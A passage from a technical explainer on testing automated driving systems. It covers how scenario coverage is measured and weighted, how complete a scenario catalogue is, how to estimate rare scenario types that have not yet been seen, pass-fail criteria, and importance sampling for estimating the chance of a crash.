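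Each new parameter multiplies the number of cells. Adding five bands of rain, three of light and four of bend radius would turn 728 cells into 43,680. If each simulation took a minute, one computer would need about 30 days to run one test per cell, for one scenario type and one software version. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) therefore limits exhaustive search to scenario spaces that are fully discrete and reasonably small.

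Smaller bins also require more tests. Halving the width of all four bins in the original cut-in raises the number of possible cells from 728 to 11,200. If a team had run one test in each of the old cells, its coverage would drop from 100 to 6.5 per cent.

The effect is easiest to see with one parameter. Suppose a team tests gaps of 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38 metres and keeps everything else fixed:

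| Width of each bin | Number of bins | Coverage from the same seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| 35 m | 1 | 100% |
| 5 m | 7 | 100% |
| 1 m | 35 | 20% |
| 0.5 m | 70 | 10% |

All of these percentages are correct, but a wide bin can hide a failure. In the earlier braking example, the ADS vehicle could avoid a crash at a gap of 8 metres but not at 6. Both gaps are in the bin from 5 to 10 metres, so a pass at 8 metres would mark the whole bin as covered even though the vehicle would crash at 6.

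Engineers would ideally place bin boundaries where the system's behaviour changes, but they usually don't know where that is before testing. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), standards and safety guidelines require well-defined coverage of the operational domain but leave the boundaries to field-specific standards or, where there are none, to expert judgement.

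### Covering pairs and triples instead

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by measuring coverage against the combinations of values for every set of *t* parameters, rather than for all parameters at once. This is called *t*-way coverage. For *t* = 2, each value of each parameter must appear with each value of every other parameter in at least one test.

Ten parameters with two values each have 1,024 full combinations, but *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) shows a set of six tests that covers every pair of values from different parameters. Six tests can be enough because each one covers 45 of the 180 pairs. For *k* two-valued parameters, the minimum number of tests is the smallest *N* for which *k* is no more than the binomial coefficient C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉). Six tests are therefore enough for up to ten parameters, and eleven parameters require seven tests.

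Full pairwise coverage of the cut-in grid needs 56 tests, far fewer than 728, because each of the eight bins for the other car's speed must be tested with each of the seven bins for the gap. But the most dangerous cut-ins combine three conditions: the ADS vehicle is fast, the other car is slow and the gap is short. Pairwise coverage can miss this combination because separate tests can cover each pair of conditions. One test could have a fast ADS vehicle and a slow car at 38 metres, another a fast ADS vehicle and a short gap behind a car at nearly the same speed, and a third a slow car and a short gap with the ADS vehicle also slow. Three-way coverage would guarantee a test of the dangerous combination, but it needs at least 224 tests.

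On the choice of *t*, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites empirical studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90 per cent of software failures, but warns that a fault may depend on more than *t* parameters. The figure comes from software in general, so it is weak evidence about a vehicle whose cameras and neural networks respond to continuous changes in light and distance. The same paper shows that an object detector's output can change with the colours of a vehicle and a pedestrian's trousers while their positions stay the same, and few engineers would have thought to include trouser colour as a parameter.

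As with the grid, teams have to exclude impossible combinations. *ComOpT* (2021) presents a tool that does this during scenario generation, for example by excluding left turns on a straight road. At each step, the tool searches for the permitted scenario that adds most to *t*-way coverage. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines two- or three-way coverage with tests at parameter boundaries, which pairwise coverage alone would not guarantee.

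Some measures blend several kinds of coverage into one score. *WM-Cov* (2026) does so for simulated drives sorted by ODD condition, interaction, risk, behaviour, failure mode and validity:

Coverage = *α* × (weighted average of coverage in each dimension) + (1 − *α*) × (coverage of selected pairs).

If a test set covers 95 per cent of the single categories and 40 per cent of the pairs, its score is 84 per cent with *α* = 0.8 and 51 per cent with *α* = 0.2. The blended score hides the weak pairwise result, so a reader needs the separate figures as well.

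### Weighting cells by how often they occur

A grid treats all cells as equally important, although drivers produce some cut-ins far more often than others. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, give each test value credit for the probability of the section of the range that it represents. For a parameter *X* with probability density *f*, a test value that represents the section from *a* to *b* contributes

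Pr(*a* ≤ *X* ≤ *b*) = ∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*, taken from *a* to *b*.

Suppose that the seven gap bins, from shortest to longest, contain 2, 5, 8, 12, 20, 25 and 28 per cent of real cut-ins. If a team tests only the three longest gaps, it covers 43 per cent of the bins but 73 per cent of the cut-ins. If it tests all but the shortest, weighted coverage rises to 98 per cent, but the untested 2 per cent are the cut-ins most likely to end in a crash.

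Weissensteiner and Stettinger suggest 99.73 per cent as a possible threshold, which is the share of a normal distribution within three standard deviations of its mean. At that threshold, no test would represent 27 in every 10,000 cut-ins. If the ADS failed in all of them, its failure rate would be 27 times the one in 10,000 claimed in the first section's example. Even within a covered section, a cut-in may not resemble the one that was tested.

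Two manufacturers might both claim full coverage of the same ODD, one with a few broad sections and the other with many narrow ones. To distinguish these claims, Weissensteiner and Stettinger also measure the variance within each section, that is, how widely the real values spread around the one tested. They choose the test values using k-means clustering, which groups nearby values and represents each group by its average. They adapt the groups so that common values have narrower sections than rare ones.

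A trial of the method covered two logical scenarios at one road intersection and used recorded traffic to estimate how often each speed, heading, lateral position and time offset occurred. To reach the same weighted variance as a method that treated all values as equally likely, it needed 83 per cent fewer tests in one scenario and 76 per cent fewer in the other. Much of that reduction comes from testing rare values more sparsely, which suits describing typical traffic but is less reassuring if the rare values are the dangerous ones. The reduction also depends on how well the recordings represent the place where the vehicle will drive.

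Their proposal also includes a formula that combines the two criteria:

Required coverage = 1 − 1 / (250*x* + 10).

For *x* = 0.02, the required coverage is 93.3 per cent. Weissensteiner and Stettinger call *x* "residual risk", but it represents the variance left by dividing parameters into sections, so 0.02 does not mean a 2 per cent chance of a crash. They offer the formula as a simplified illustration and do not derive it from accident data.

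### Graphs and automatic labels

Scenario types and grids are awkward to use when the number of road users varies. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, instead represent each traffic scene as a graph. Each road user is a node, and edges show whether one follows another, drives in a neighbouring lane or comes from the opposite direction. They drew 18 small graphs of common situations, such as a cut-in or a line of vehicles at an intersection, and used software to search for these patterns in larger scenes.

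They compared 17,000 real scenes from Argoverse 2.0, recorded in six American cities, with 2,050 scenes simulated in CARLA. Across both sets, the 18 patterns achieved 62 per cent coverage of the nodes. The differences between the two sets are more useful than that total:

| Pattern | Share of Argoverse scenes | Share of CARLA scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-out at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Opposite traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
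| One isolated vehicle following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |

In a cut-out, the car ahead leaves the lane and may reveal something in front of it. This pattern has a frequency of 0.3 per cent in CARLA and is 27 times as common in the real Argoverse data. A yes-or-no rule would count it as covered in CARLA and would not reflect the difference in frequency. Mühlenstädt and Bause also found gaps within patterns, including speeds that were common in Argoverse and almost absent from CARLA.

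They also trained a neural network to turn each graph into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes lie close together. A team could then look for real scenes with no simulated scene nearby, without drawing patterns by hand. It would still have to choose a distance that counts as nearby, which raises the same problem as choosing a bin width. Both methods compare a test set with a reference set, so a situation missing from both the test set and Argoverse would not show up as a gap.

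*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) addresses the cost of labelling scenes. The researchers used 90,000 scenes from the fleet of Nuro, an American developer of automated vehicles, and 68 types of traffic conflict from a large study of human driving. They first trained a vision-language model, which processes images and text, on 8,000 labelled scenes. That model labelled another 80,000, and they used most of these to train SCOUT. SCOUT is a much smaller model that works from data the vehicle's sensors and software have already processed.

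On 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT had an F1 score of 0.80 and the larger model 0.84. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, the larger model 69.4 seconds, and a person 10 to 15 minutes. But the reference labels came from a mostly automated tool, which the researchers treated as equivalent to human judgement, so the scores measure agreement with that tool and would not reveal any systematic mistakes it makes.

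SCOUT labels what a scene contains, which supplies the numerator of a coverage figure, but it does not report a coverage percentage. Its average precision was 0.82, so roughly one in five of its positive labels was wrong in a typical group of conflicts. This hardly matters for a common conflict, but a single false label could mark a rare type as covered when the fleet has never encountered it, so a person should check the labels wherever the count is low.

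A team that finds a gap in coverage can try to fill it with synthetic scenes. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows one that Nuro generated for this purpose from a plain-language description. A synthetic scene raises the coverage percentage as much as a recorded one, even if it is unrealistic.

Higher coverage does not always mean better tests. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) simulated pedestrians who stepped into the road in front of a car. Each test was meant to produce a near-collision and ended when one occurred. When there were few pedestrians, those with more sophisticated decision-making covered fewer situations than simpler ones because they caused near-collisions sooner.

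### What the standards require

Two ISO standards give developers a common procedure. ISO 34504, published in 2024, categorises scenarios by tags, so two companies can label a cut-in the same way. De Gelder and colleagues recommend using these tags in their formula when the manufacturer has written its ODD according to ISO 34503. This would at least make the denominators easier to compare.

ISO 34505, from June 2025, describes how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases. According to ISO, it includes methods for assessing coverage of functional and technical requirements, the operational domain and the test criteria. It treats a test's exposure in reality separately from coverage. The clause on coverage of executed tests contains "Recommendations", while the other clauses on evaluating completed tests contain "Requirements". The final draft notes that, for some attributes, scenarios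 at the boundary of the ODD are more critical than others. An unweighted coverage percentage does not reflect this difference.

There is no generally accepted threshold for scenario coverage, even though the UN's assessment framework requires tests to cover the ODD adequately. De Gelder and colleagues leave suitable thresholds to future research and expect them to depend on the tags, the number of examples required and the definition of a relevant road user. A standard that required 95 per cent coverage would also have to specify choices like these. Otherwise, the team with seven cut-in tests could raise its coverage from 20 per cent to a passing level by widening its bins from 1 metre to 5.

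## Scenarios missing from the catalogue

Every coverage percentage in the last section was calculated from a list of scenario types that the team drew up itself. Suppose the maker of the imaginary motorway system has a catalogue of twelve types and has tested them all. Its coverage is 12/12, or 100 per cent, but nobody thought to list a car coming the wrong way down the carriageway. Adding that type lowers coverage to 12/13, or 92 per cent, although the vehicle and its tests have not changed.

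Completeness is the degree to which the catalogue includes everything relevant that occurs in the domain. Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, define coverage as a quantity but treat completeness as a yes-or-no question of whether a catalogue captures all the relevant driving situations adequately for a given use. De Gelder and colleagues treat completeness as a matter of degree but leave measuring it to future research. Calculating a percentage would require the number of missing scenario types, which nobody knows. Evidence of completeness therefore has to come from outside the catalogue.

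### What ISO 21448 asks about the unknown

A vehicle can cause a crash when none of its parts is faulty. For example, an emergency braking system might mistake a road sign for a car ahead and brake hard. ISO (2022) deals with such cases in the standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the Intended Functionality*, and calls the circumstance that sets off the mistake a triggering condition. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas:

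| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The same scenario can be hazardous for one system and harmless for another. Developers can shrink Area 2, the known hazardous scenarios, by improving the design or restricting the function, for instance by excluding rain from the ODD. To shrink Area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, they usually have to find the scenarios first. Listing every scenario type would not empty Area 3, because an untested variant of a listed type, such as a cut-in at 6 metres, can also be an unknown hazardous scenario.

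As Betschinske and colleagues summarise ISO 21448, developers must show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3) meets the acceptance criteria, such as one accident per stated number of kilometres. They don't have to find every such scenario. The standard recommends exploring real traffic and long-term fleet testing. After release, the manufacturer must also monitor vehicles in use and check whether its estimate of the residual risk was accurate.

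### Where catalogues come from

Many catalogues begin with driving data, which engineers cut into scenarios and sort with rules or with software that groups similar ones. The recordings also show how often each scenario type occurs, but they miss whatever did not happen where and when they were made. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues warn in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (2019) that more data from flat regions will probably not reveal the scenario types found in mountainous ones.

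Crash records contain dangerous events that a team might wait years to record itself. Glasmacher and colleagues list several catalogues of this kind, including the crash types in an American database of fatal accidents and a German three-digit classification. These records cover situations in which human drivers crash, so they contain little about situations that people handle easily and a machine may not, such as driving past a road sign that resembles a car.

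Experts can list a scenario before it has happened. Some work from experience, while others derive scenarios from an ontology, a structured description of the things in traffic and the relations between them. Glasmacher and colleagues find catalogues based on experience hard to check for completeness because the experts rarely record their assumptions and reasoning. Experts can also overlook what is unfamiliar to them. A team in Munich, for example, might easily leave out the kangaroo, which Hauer and colleagues mention as a single added object that can challenge a driving system.

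Combining scenario sources helps because they have different gaps. An annex to ISO 34502 (2022) covers another method, constrained random testing, for identifying unknown critical scenarios. However, a longer list of scenarios doesn't provide an estimate of what is still missing.

### How long a rare type can stay hidden

Suppose each scenario a vehicle meets has probability *p* of belonging to a certain type, independently of the others. The chance that the type has not appeared after *n* scenarios is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 100,000, a team that records 100,000 scenarios would meet the type once on average, but has about a 37 per cent chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 300,000 scenarios, and reducing it to 1 per cent takes about 460,000. A fleet that meets ten million scenarios a day would meet this type about 100 times a day.

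Hauer and colleagues turn this reasoning into a rule for when to stop collecting data. They treat it as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many football stickers it takes to complete an album when some are rarer than others. The team sorts its recordings into scenario types and calculates how often each occurs. It then adds one hypothetical undiscovered type with a chosen probability and scales down the other probabilities so that the total remains 1. A computer draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, including the hypothetical one, and repeats this many times. The threshold is the number of draws that is enough to complete the collection in, say, 99 per cent of the repetitions. If the team has more recordings than that and has found no new type, it can stop.

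In one of Hauer and colleagues' invented examples, a team has 50,000 motorway scenarios of 45 types. At 99 per cent confidence, the method requires 46,561 scenarios if a hypothetical type has a probability of 0.0001, so the team has enough. If the probability is 0.00001, it requires 512,982, so the team must collect more. The simple formula should give nearly the same answers when the hypothetical type is much rarer than all the others. It gives a close figure in the first case, 46,050, but only 460,515 in the second. Hauer and colleagues do not explain why their second figure is 11 per cent higher.

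Hauer and colleagues conclude from the first case that, with a probability of 99 per cent, no new type with a probability of 0.0001 or more exists. This overstates the result, which is that such a type, if it exists, would have had a 99 per cent chance of appearing. Engineers who were 90 per cent sure beforehand that one existed should still put the chance at about 8 per cent. The method also adds only one hypothetical type. If ten exist, each with a 1 per cent chance of not appearing, the chance of missing at least one is nearly 10 per cent. Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose the probability in advance, and any number of types rarer than the chosen value could exist.

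### Estimating the total probability of unseen types

Alan Turing and I. J. Good approached the problem differently while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). Their method estimates the probability that the next encounter will be of a type not yet seen. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls this the missing probability mass. The Good-Turing estimate is

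Unseen probability ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / *n*.

Suppose a team has recorded 100,000 scenarios of 60 types, and 12 of those types appeared only once. The estimated share of scenarios belonging to types missing from the catalogue is then 12/100,000, or 0.012 per cent, which is about 120 of the next million scenarios. If the ADS failed in one in twelve of these, those failures alone would reach the limit of ten per million in the first section's domain-wide claim.

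The estimate works because the number of types seen exactly once indicates how much probability belongs to types not yet seen. A type with probability *p* contributes, on average, *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ to the unseen probability. Its chance of being seen exactly once is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which divided by *n* is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. For rare types the two expressions are almost equal, so their sums over all types are almost equal too.

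The estimate gives only the total, so it doesn't show whether the 0.012 per cent consists of one type or a thousand, or whether any of them is dangerous. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to conditions that appear in the data, but too rarely to support reliable performance.

A team that recalculates the estimate every week and stops as soon as it falls below a target will tend to stop in a week when the estimate is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs an upper bound that remains valid whenever the team decides to stop. On records of AI coding agents rather than vehicles, it was tighter than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checks. The new bound covers only unseen kinds of failure, which is closer to ISO 21448's Area 3 than a count of all unseen scenario types would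 be.

### An argument for sufficient completeness

Glasmacher and colleagues combine statistics of this kind with reasoning about how the catalogue was built. They draw their argument as a tree, using goal structuring notation. The top claim is that the catalogue is complete, and the subclaims below it cover six layers of description: the road network, roadside structures, temporary changes to either, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. For each subclaim they state the opposite, for instance that the list of interactions between road users is incomplete, and look for evidence to refute it.

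Their worked example concerns moving objects, which they divide into "base scenarios", each an interaction between the ADS vehicle and one other road user. They give two kinds of evidence that their list of base scenarios is complete. First, they derive the list from the meaningful combinations of properties in an ontology, so the list should be complete if the ontology contains every relevant property of traffic. Second, they use inD, a set of drone recordings with 13,499 trajectories at four urban intersections. Software found 59,253 base scenarios in the recordings, with at least one in every second.

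That result is 100 per cent time coverage, and the last section showed that a broad enough scenario type can always produce it. Glasmacher and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring positive definitions, because a category defined by exclusion, such as "non-vehicle", would absorb anything unfamiliar. They also plot the number of base scenarios and parameter values observed as the data grow, and both curves level off. How flat the curves must be depends on the probabilities and confidence that the safety argument requires, which they do not specify.

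They use inD to demonstrate the method and describe it as far from complete for a realistic ODD. The argument also assumes that the six layers can describe everything relevant and that the system reacts only to the movements of other road users. It does not cover perception problems. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. A pedestrian in a yellow raincoat has an ordinary trajectory, so the argument could succeed even if the vehicle fails to detect them.

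VV Methods, a German research project coordinated by Bosch and BMW, makes a stronger claim. In *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper*, Galbas, Nolte and colleagues (2024) say they have a formal proof that they can generate a "sufficiently complete" model of the ODD, and a validation step that finds no new unknown scenario. A proof can show that a catalogue follows from its ontology, but not that the ontology contains everything on the road. The claim therefore depends heavily on the validation step, and finding nothing new is weak evidence unless the team has examined many independent encounters.

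### Recordings that repeat each other, and traffic that changes

Real encounters are rarely independent. When a burst pipe floods a carriageway, every passing car meets the same flood. Suppose flooded lanes account for one in 100,000 encounters but always come in groups of 50. A team should then expect one flood per five million encounters, and its chance of seeing none in 100,000 is 98 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if encounters were independent. The grouping also makes the Good-Turing estimate too low, because each flood adds 50 examples at once and the type never counts as "seen once". Counting separate days or incidents instead of vehicles would help, but would leave a much smaller *n*.

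All these methods also assume that the recordings represent the traffic the vehicle will meet. Li and colleagues' method can correct for a known difference between test and deployment, but a developer who has never recorded in the mountains doesn't know what the difference is. Recordings can also become outdated. Those made before electric scooters arrived contain no evidence about scooters, however many recordings there are. Glasmacher and colleagues accept that new kinds of road user or road layout can make a complete catalogue incomplete, and recommend regularly comparing it with current traffic.

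New software can also change which scenarios a vehicle encounters. In an example from Hauer and colleagues, one version of a system changes lanes into a tight gap, while another keeps larger distances and stays in its lane. The second version will encounter fewer tight lane changes, and perhaps more scenarios of other kinds.

### When categories are too coarse

A team can make its catalogue look complete by merging types. If the team with 12 types seen once had filed them all under "other unusual event", the Good-Turing estimate would have been zero. Very fine categories make a catalogue look incomplete. No two cut-ins have exactly the same speeds and gaps, so if every difference defined a new type, the estimate would stay at 100 per cent.

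Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, show how much this choice matters. They trained a neural network on 9,841 three-second scenarios from HighD and had it sort them into catalogues of different sizes. They then applied Hauer's method, with 95 per cent confidence and a hypothetical new type of probability 0.001:

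| Categories in the catalogue | Scenarios required |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

The training data would be large enough for the coarsest catalogue but far too small for the other two. The figures are approximate because running the full number of simulations was impractical. The jump between the first two rows probably comes from a category with a single recorded scenario, since it takes about 29,500 draws to have a 95 per cent chance of including a type that makes up one in 9,841 scenarios. Roßberg and colleagues had balanced the data to contain about equal numbers of vehicles staying in lane, changing left and changing right, so a probability of 0.001 in this data does not represent how often a scenario occurs on the road.

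Their network assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category and has no option for "none of these". It receives only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so a kangaroo would not appear in the input. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the number of categories. Fewer categories require less data but may group scenarios that have little in common.

Some new scenarios consist entirely of familiar elements. In one of Koopman's examples, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, and the vehicle should stop and then continue when the way is clear. In another, a construction worker holds up a stop sign, and the vehicle has to wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Both scenarios would fall under the same heading in a catalogue with the tags "stop sign" and "pedestrian".

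### The heavy tail

Even with independent data and well-chosen categories, there may be too many rare types of scenario to find them all. Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds in which a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. These form a "heavy tail" of events that are very rare individually but common in total.

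A billion miles of testing produces about 1,000 surprises in either world. In the first, the team sees each kind of surprise about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. In the second, the team sees only 1 per cent of the kinds, and after it fixes all of those, the vehicle still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

The team can tell these two worlds apart well before a billion miles by counting the kinds of surprise it has seen only once. After 100 million miles, it would have met about 100 surprises. About 37 of them would be the only one of their kind so far in the first world, compared with nearly all of them in the second. A team that keeps finding new kinds of problem should therefore suspect a heavy tail, however many it has fixed.

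*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the distribution of scenarios has a heavy tail, finding enough of what ISO 21448 calls unknown hazardous scenarios may be economically infeasible, even when all the evidence about known hazards supports deployment.

It is still uncertain how heavy the tail is in real traffic, and Koopman puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide. In a later essay, Koopman argues that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and learned that there are too many edge cases to catch them all, which is why they employ remote human assistants. The use of assistants is good evidence that surprises remain, but weaker evidence about how their frequencies are distributed.

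If the tail is heavy, the vehicle has to handle scenarios that nobody has listed. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that the vehicle will need a way to detect surprises to remain safe. Koopman considers this detection problem far from solved, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations and may not request help.

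## Estimating failure within one type of scenario

Once a scenario type such as cut-ins is in the catalogue, a team can try to estimate how often its ADS fails in those scenarios. The team first needs a rule for deciding which runs count as failures.

### Collisions, near misses and broken rules

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) distinguishes prescriptive rules from risk-based ones. An ADS must satisfy a prescriptive rule in every run. For example, it must never collide when all other road users behave reasonably, and one such collision fails the whole system. Risk-based rules cover situations in which even a good driver sometimes crashes because someone else drives badly. For these, the team assigns each run a severity level and checks how often each level occurs over many runs.

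How often is acceptable depends on how often vehicles meet the scenario type. Myers and Saigol use

Acceptable failure probability = *λ* / *e*,

where *λ* is the number of such outcomes per hour that the regulator tolerates and *e* is the number of times per hour that a vehicle meets the scenario type. If the regulator tolerates one serious crash from cut-ins per million hours, and a vehicle meets three cut-ins an hour, the ADS may have one serious crash in three million cut-ins. The limit applies to each type separately. A developer who split cut-ins into "from the left" and "from the right" would therefore double the total allowance, unless the regulator halved *λ*.

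SAE's *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (2025), known as J3237, provides metrics for such rules. Shinde and colleagues apply three of them to lane changes: lane departures, aggressive acceleration, and violations of the safety envelope, roughly the margin a vehicle should keep from others. An outside tester can calculate all three without data from inside the ADS. But users of J3237 choose their own thresholds, so two companies could report different numbers of violations from the same drive.

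The rule for what counts as a failure can change the result several times over. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial automated truck in simulated cut-ins. One set of 300 runs contained nine collisions and ten near misses, in which the time to collision (how long two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed) fell below 1.5 seconds. In four of the nine collisions, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could, so Warner and colleagues blame the planner for only five. The 300 runs contain 5 failures if only those five collisions count, 9 if all collisions count, and 19 if near misses count too.

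A low collision rate supports a claim about crashes, and a low near-miss rate supports one about safety margins. Myers and Saigol suggest relying on less serious outcomes where serious ones are too rare to measure, citing a principle from workplace safety that minor and major accidents rise and fall together. The principle is doubtful for an ADS, because one whose cameras fail to register a stationary lorry may hit it at full speed without any earlier near misses. Compliance with traffic rules is a separate measure, since a vehicle can obey every rule and still crash, or break one by crossing a solid line to avoid a crash.

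### From a range of cut-ins to a failure probability

With the rule settled, the team needs to know which cut-ins drivers actually make. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and fitted a distribution to two parameters: the gap and the difference in speed when the other car begins to move over. The two have to be fitted together because drivers may leave short gaps mostly when the speeds are similar. A team that drew gaps and speed differences separately would then generate dangerous combinations that rarely occur.

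In a simpler case, only the gap varies. The speeds and the one-second delay before braking come from the example in the first section. The gaps follow the invented distribution from the section on coverage, in which 2 per cent are between 5 and 10 metres. If the ADS vehicle can brake at up to 8 m/s², it needs a gap of at least about 7.5 metres to avoid a collision. If those 2 per cent are spread evenly between 5 and 10 metres, about 1 per cent of all cut-ins are too close.

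The team doesn't know this, so it draws 1,000 gaps at random from the distribution, simulates each cut-in and counts the collisions. If it counts ten, it estimates a collision rate of 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. If it also counted near misses, using Warner and colleagues' 1.5-second threshold, the true rate would be about 6 per cent even with the hardest possible braking.

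A team needs many more runs to estimate the probability of a rarer failure. To estimate a small probability *θ* to within 30 per cent of its value, at 90 per cent confidence, it needs roughly 30/*θ* runs. That is 3,000 runs if the failure probability is 1 per cent and 300,000 if it is one in 10,000.

Showing that the probability is below a limit takes fewer runs if the ADS never fails. The calculation is the same as for a scenario type that has not yet appeared. For a limit of *θ*, about 3/*θ* failure-free runs are enough for 95 per cent confidence, so a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs. Betschinske and colleagues take the equivalent formula for driven distance from ISO 21448. They add that a team may not simply extend the test after a failure, because a team that keeps testing until the system passes will accept too many unsafe systems.

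Myers and Saigol consider a very low limit, where the acceptable probability of a severe outcome is one in ten million. An ADS exactly at this limit would complete ten million runs without a severe outcome 37 per cent of the time, so even a perfect record over that many runs would not prove an ADS safe. Two severe outcomes would not prove it unsafe either. Myers and Saigol put the chance of such a result at 18 per cent for an ADS at the limit, though the usual exact calculation gives 26 per cent. The verdict then depends on the burden of proof. If the regulator presumes a system safe until tests show otherwise, a developer can pass by running very few tests.

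### Drawing dangerous cut-ins more often

In the example, 98 per cent of the runs have gaps above 10 metres and end without a collision. Importance sampling spends fewer runs on them. The team draws scenarios from a distribution *g* that contains more dangerous cases than the natural distribution *f*, and corrects for this by giving each run a weight:

*w*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) / *g*(*x*).

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs. If a certain cut-in is 25 times as common in the tests as on the road, each failure in it counts as 1/25 of a failure.

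| How the team draws gaps | Runs that fail | Weight of each failure | Estimate | Runs needed for a 30% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As real drivers leave them | 1.0% | 1 | 1.0% | 3,000 |
| Evenly from 5 to 40 m | 7.1% | 0.14 | 1.0% | 390 |
| Half from 5 to 10 m, the rest as real drivers leave them above 10 m | 25% | 0.04 | 1.0% | 90 |

All three methods give the right answer on average, but the last needs about 1/33 as many runs. The reduction can be much larger when failures are rarer.

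In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, showed this for whole stretches of traffic. They simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, where a simple driving model crashed about once in 6.3 million drives. They then trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous moves, which raised the crash rate to about one in 310. After weighting, the estimated crash rate agreed with the estimate from natural traffic, but required about 91,000 drives instead of 190 million.

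A drive involves many decisions by many vehicles, and its weight is the product of the ratios for all those decisions. If most ratios differed from 1, the weights would vary so widely that a few drives would dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues therefore altered the behavior of only the most critical vehicle, and only at critical moments, so that almost all the ratios stayed at 1.

More recently, Liu and colleagues applied the approach to a complete route, testing Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS, on about 3,500 laps of a simulated town with intersections and roundabouts. They estimated three crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. This was an easy case for the method, because about 10,000 miles of ordinary simulation would produce enough crashes to estimate a rate that high. A system as safe as a human would need about ten million miles.

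Subset simulation can also estimate the probability of rare failures. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), it splits the probability of a rare event into a product of larger probabilities. For example, a team might run 1,000 natural cut-ins and keep the tenth in which the vehicles came closest. The team then generates 1,000 variations that come at least as close, keeps the closest tenth of those, and repeats this step. If a tenth of the runs at the fourth stage end in collisions, the probability of a collision is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. This takes 4,000 runs instead of 300,000, though in practice a team needs more because the variations resemble each other.

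Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already use such techniques, but that scenarios with many parameters limit them. In reliability engineering more broadly, *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates of probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000 in numerical examples. The limit of one serious crash in three million cut-ins is well below that range.

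### What spoils a weighted estimate

A team that is confident about where its ADS fails may concentrate on the wrong cases. Suppose the ADS in the example also has a perception fault that makes it crash in 5 per cent of cut-ins with gaps between 20 and 25 metres. Such gaps occur in 12 per cent of all cut-ins, so the true failure probability is 1.6 per cent. A team that tests only gaps below 10 metres will still estimate 1 per cent, and further runs will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Feng and colleagues state that *g* must be above zero wherever a failure can occur in natural traffic, a condition this team has broken.

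Even when the condition is satisfied, the estimate can still be unreliable if there are few runs. With the last method in the table, each failure at 20 to 25 metres has a weight of 1.96, 49 times that of a failure at a short gap. In about three out of four series of 90 runs, no such failure appears and the estimate stays near 1 per cent. If one appears, the estimate rises to about 3 per cent. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error guarantees for a limited number of samples, which would be more trustworthy here than the usual interval.

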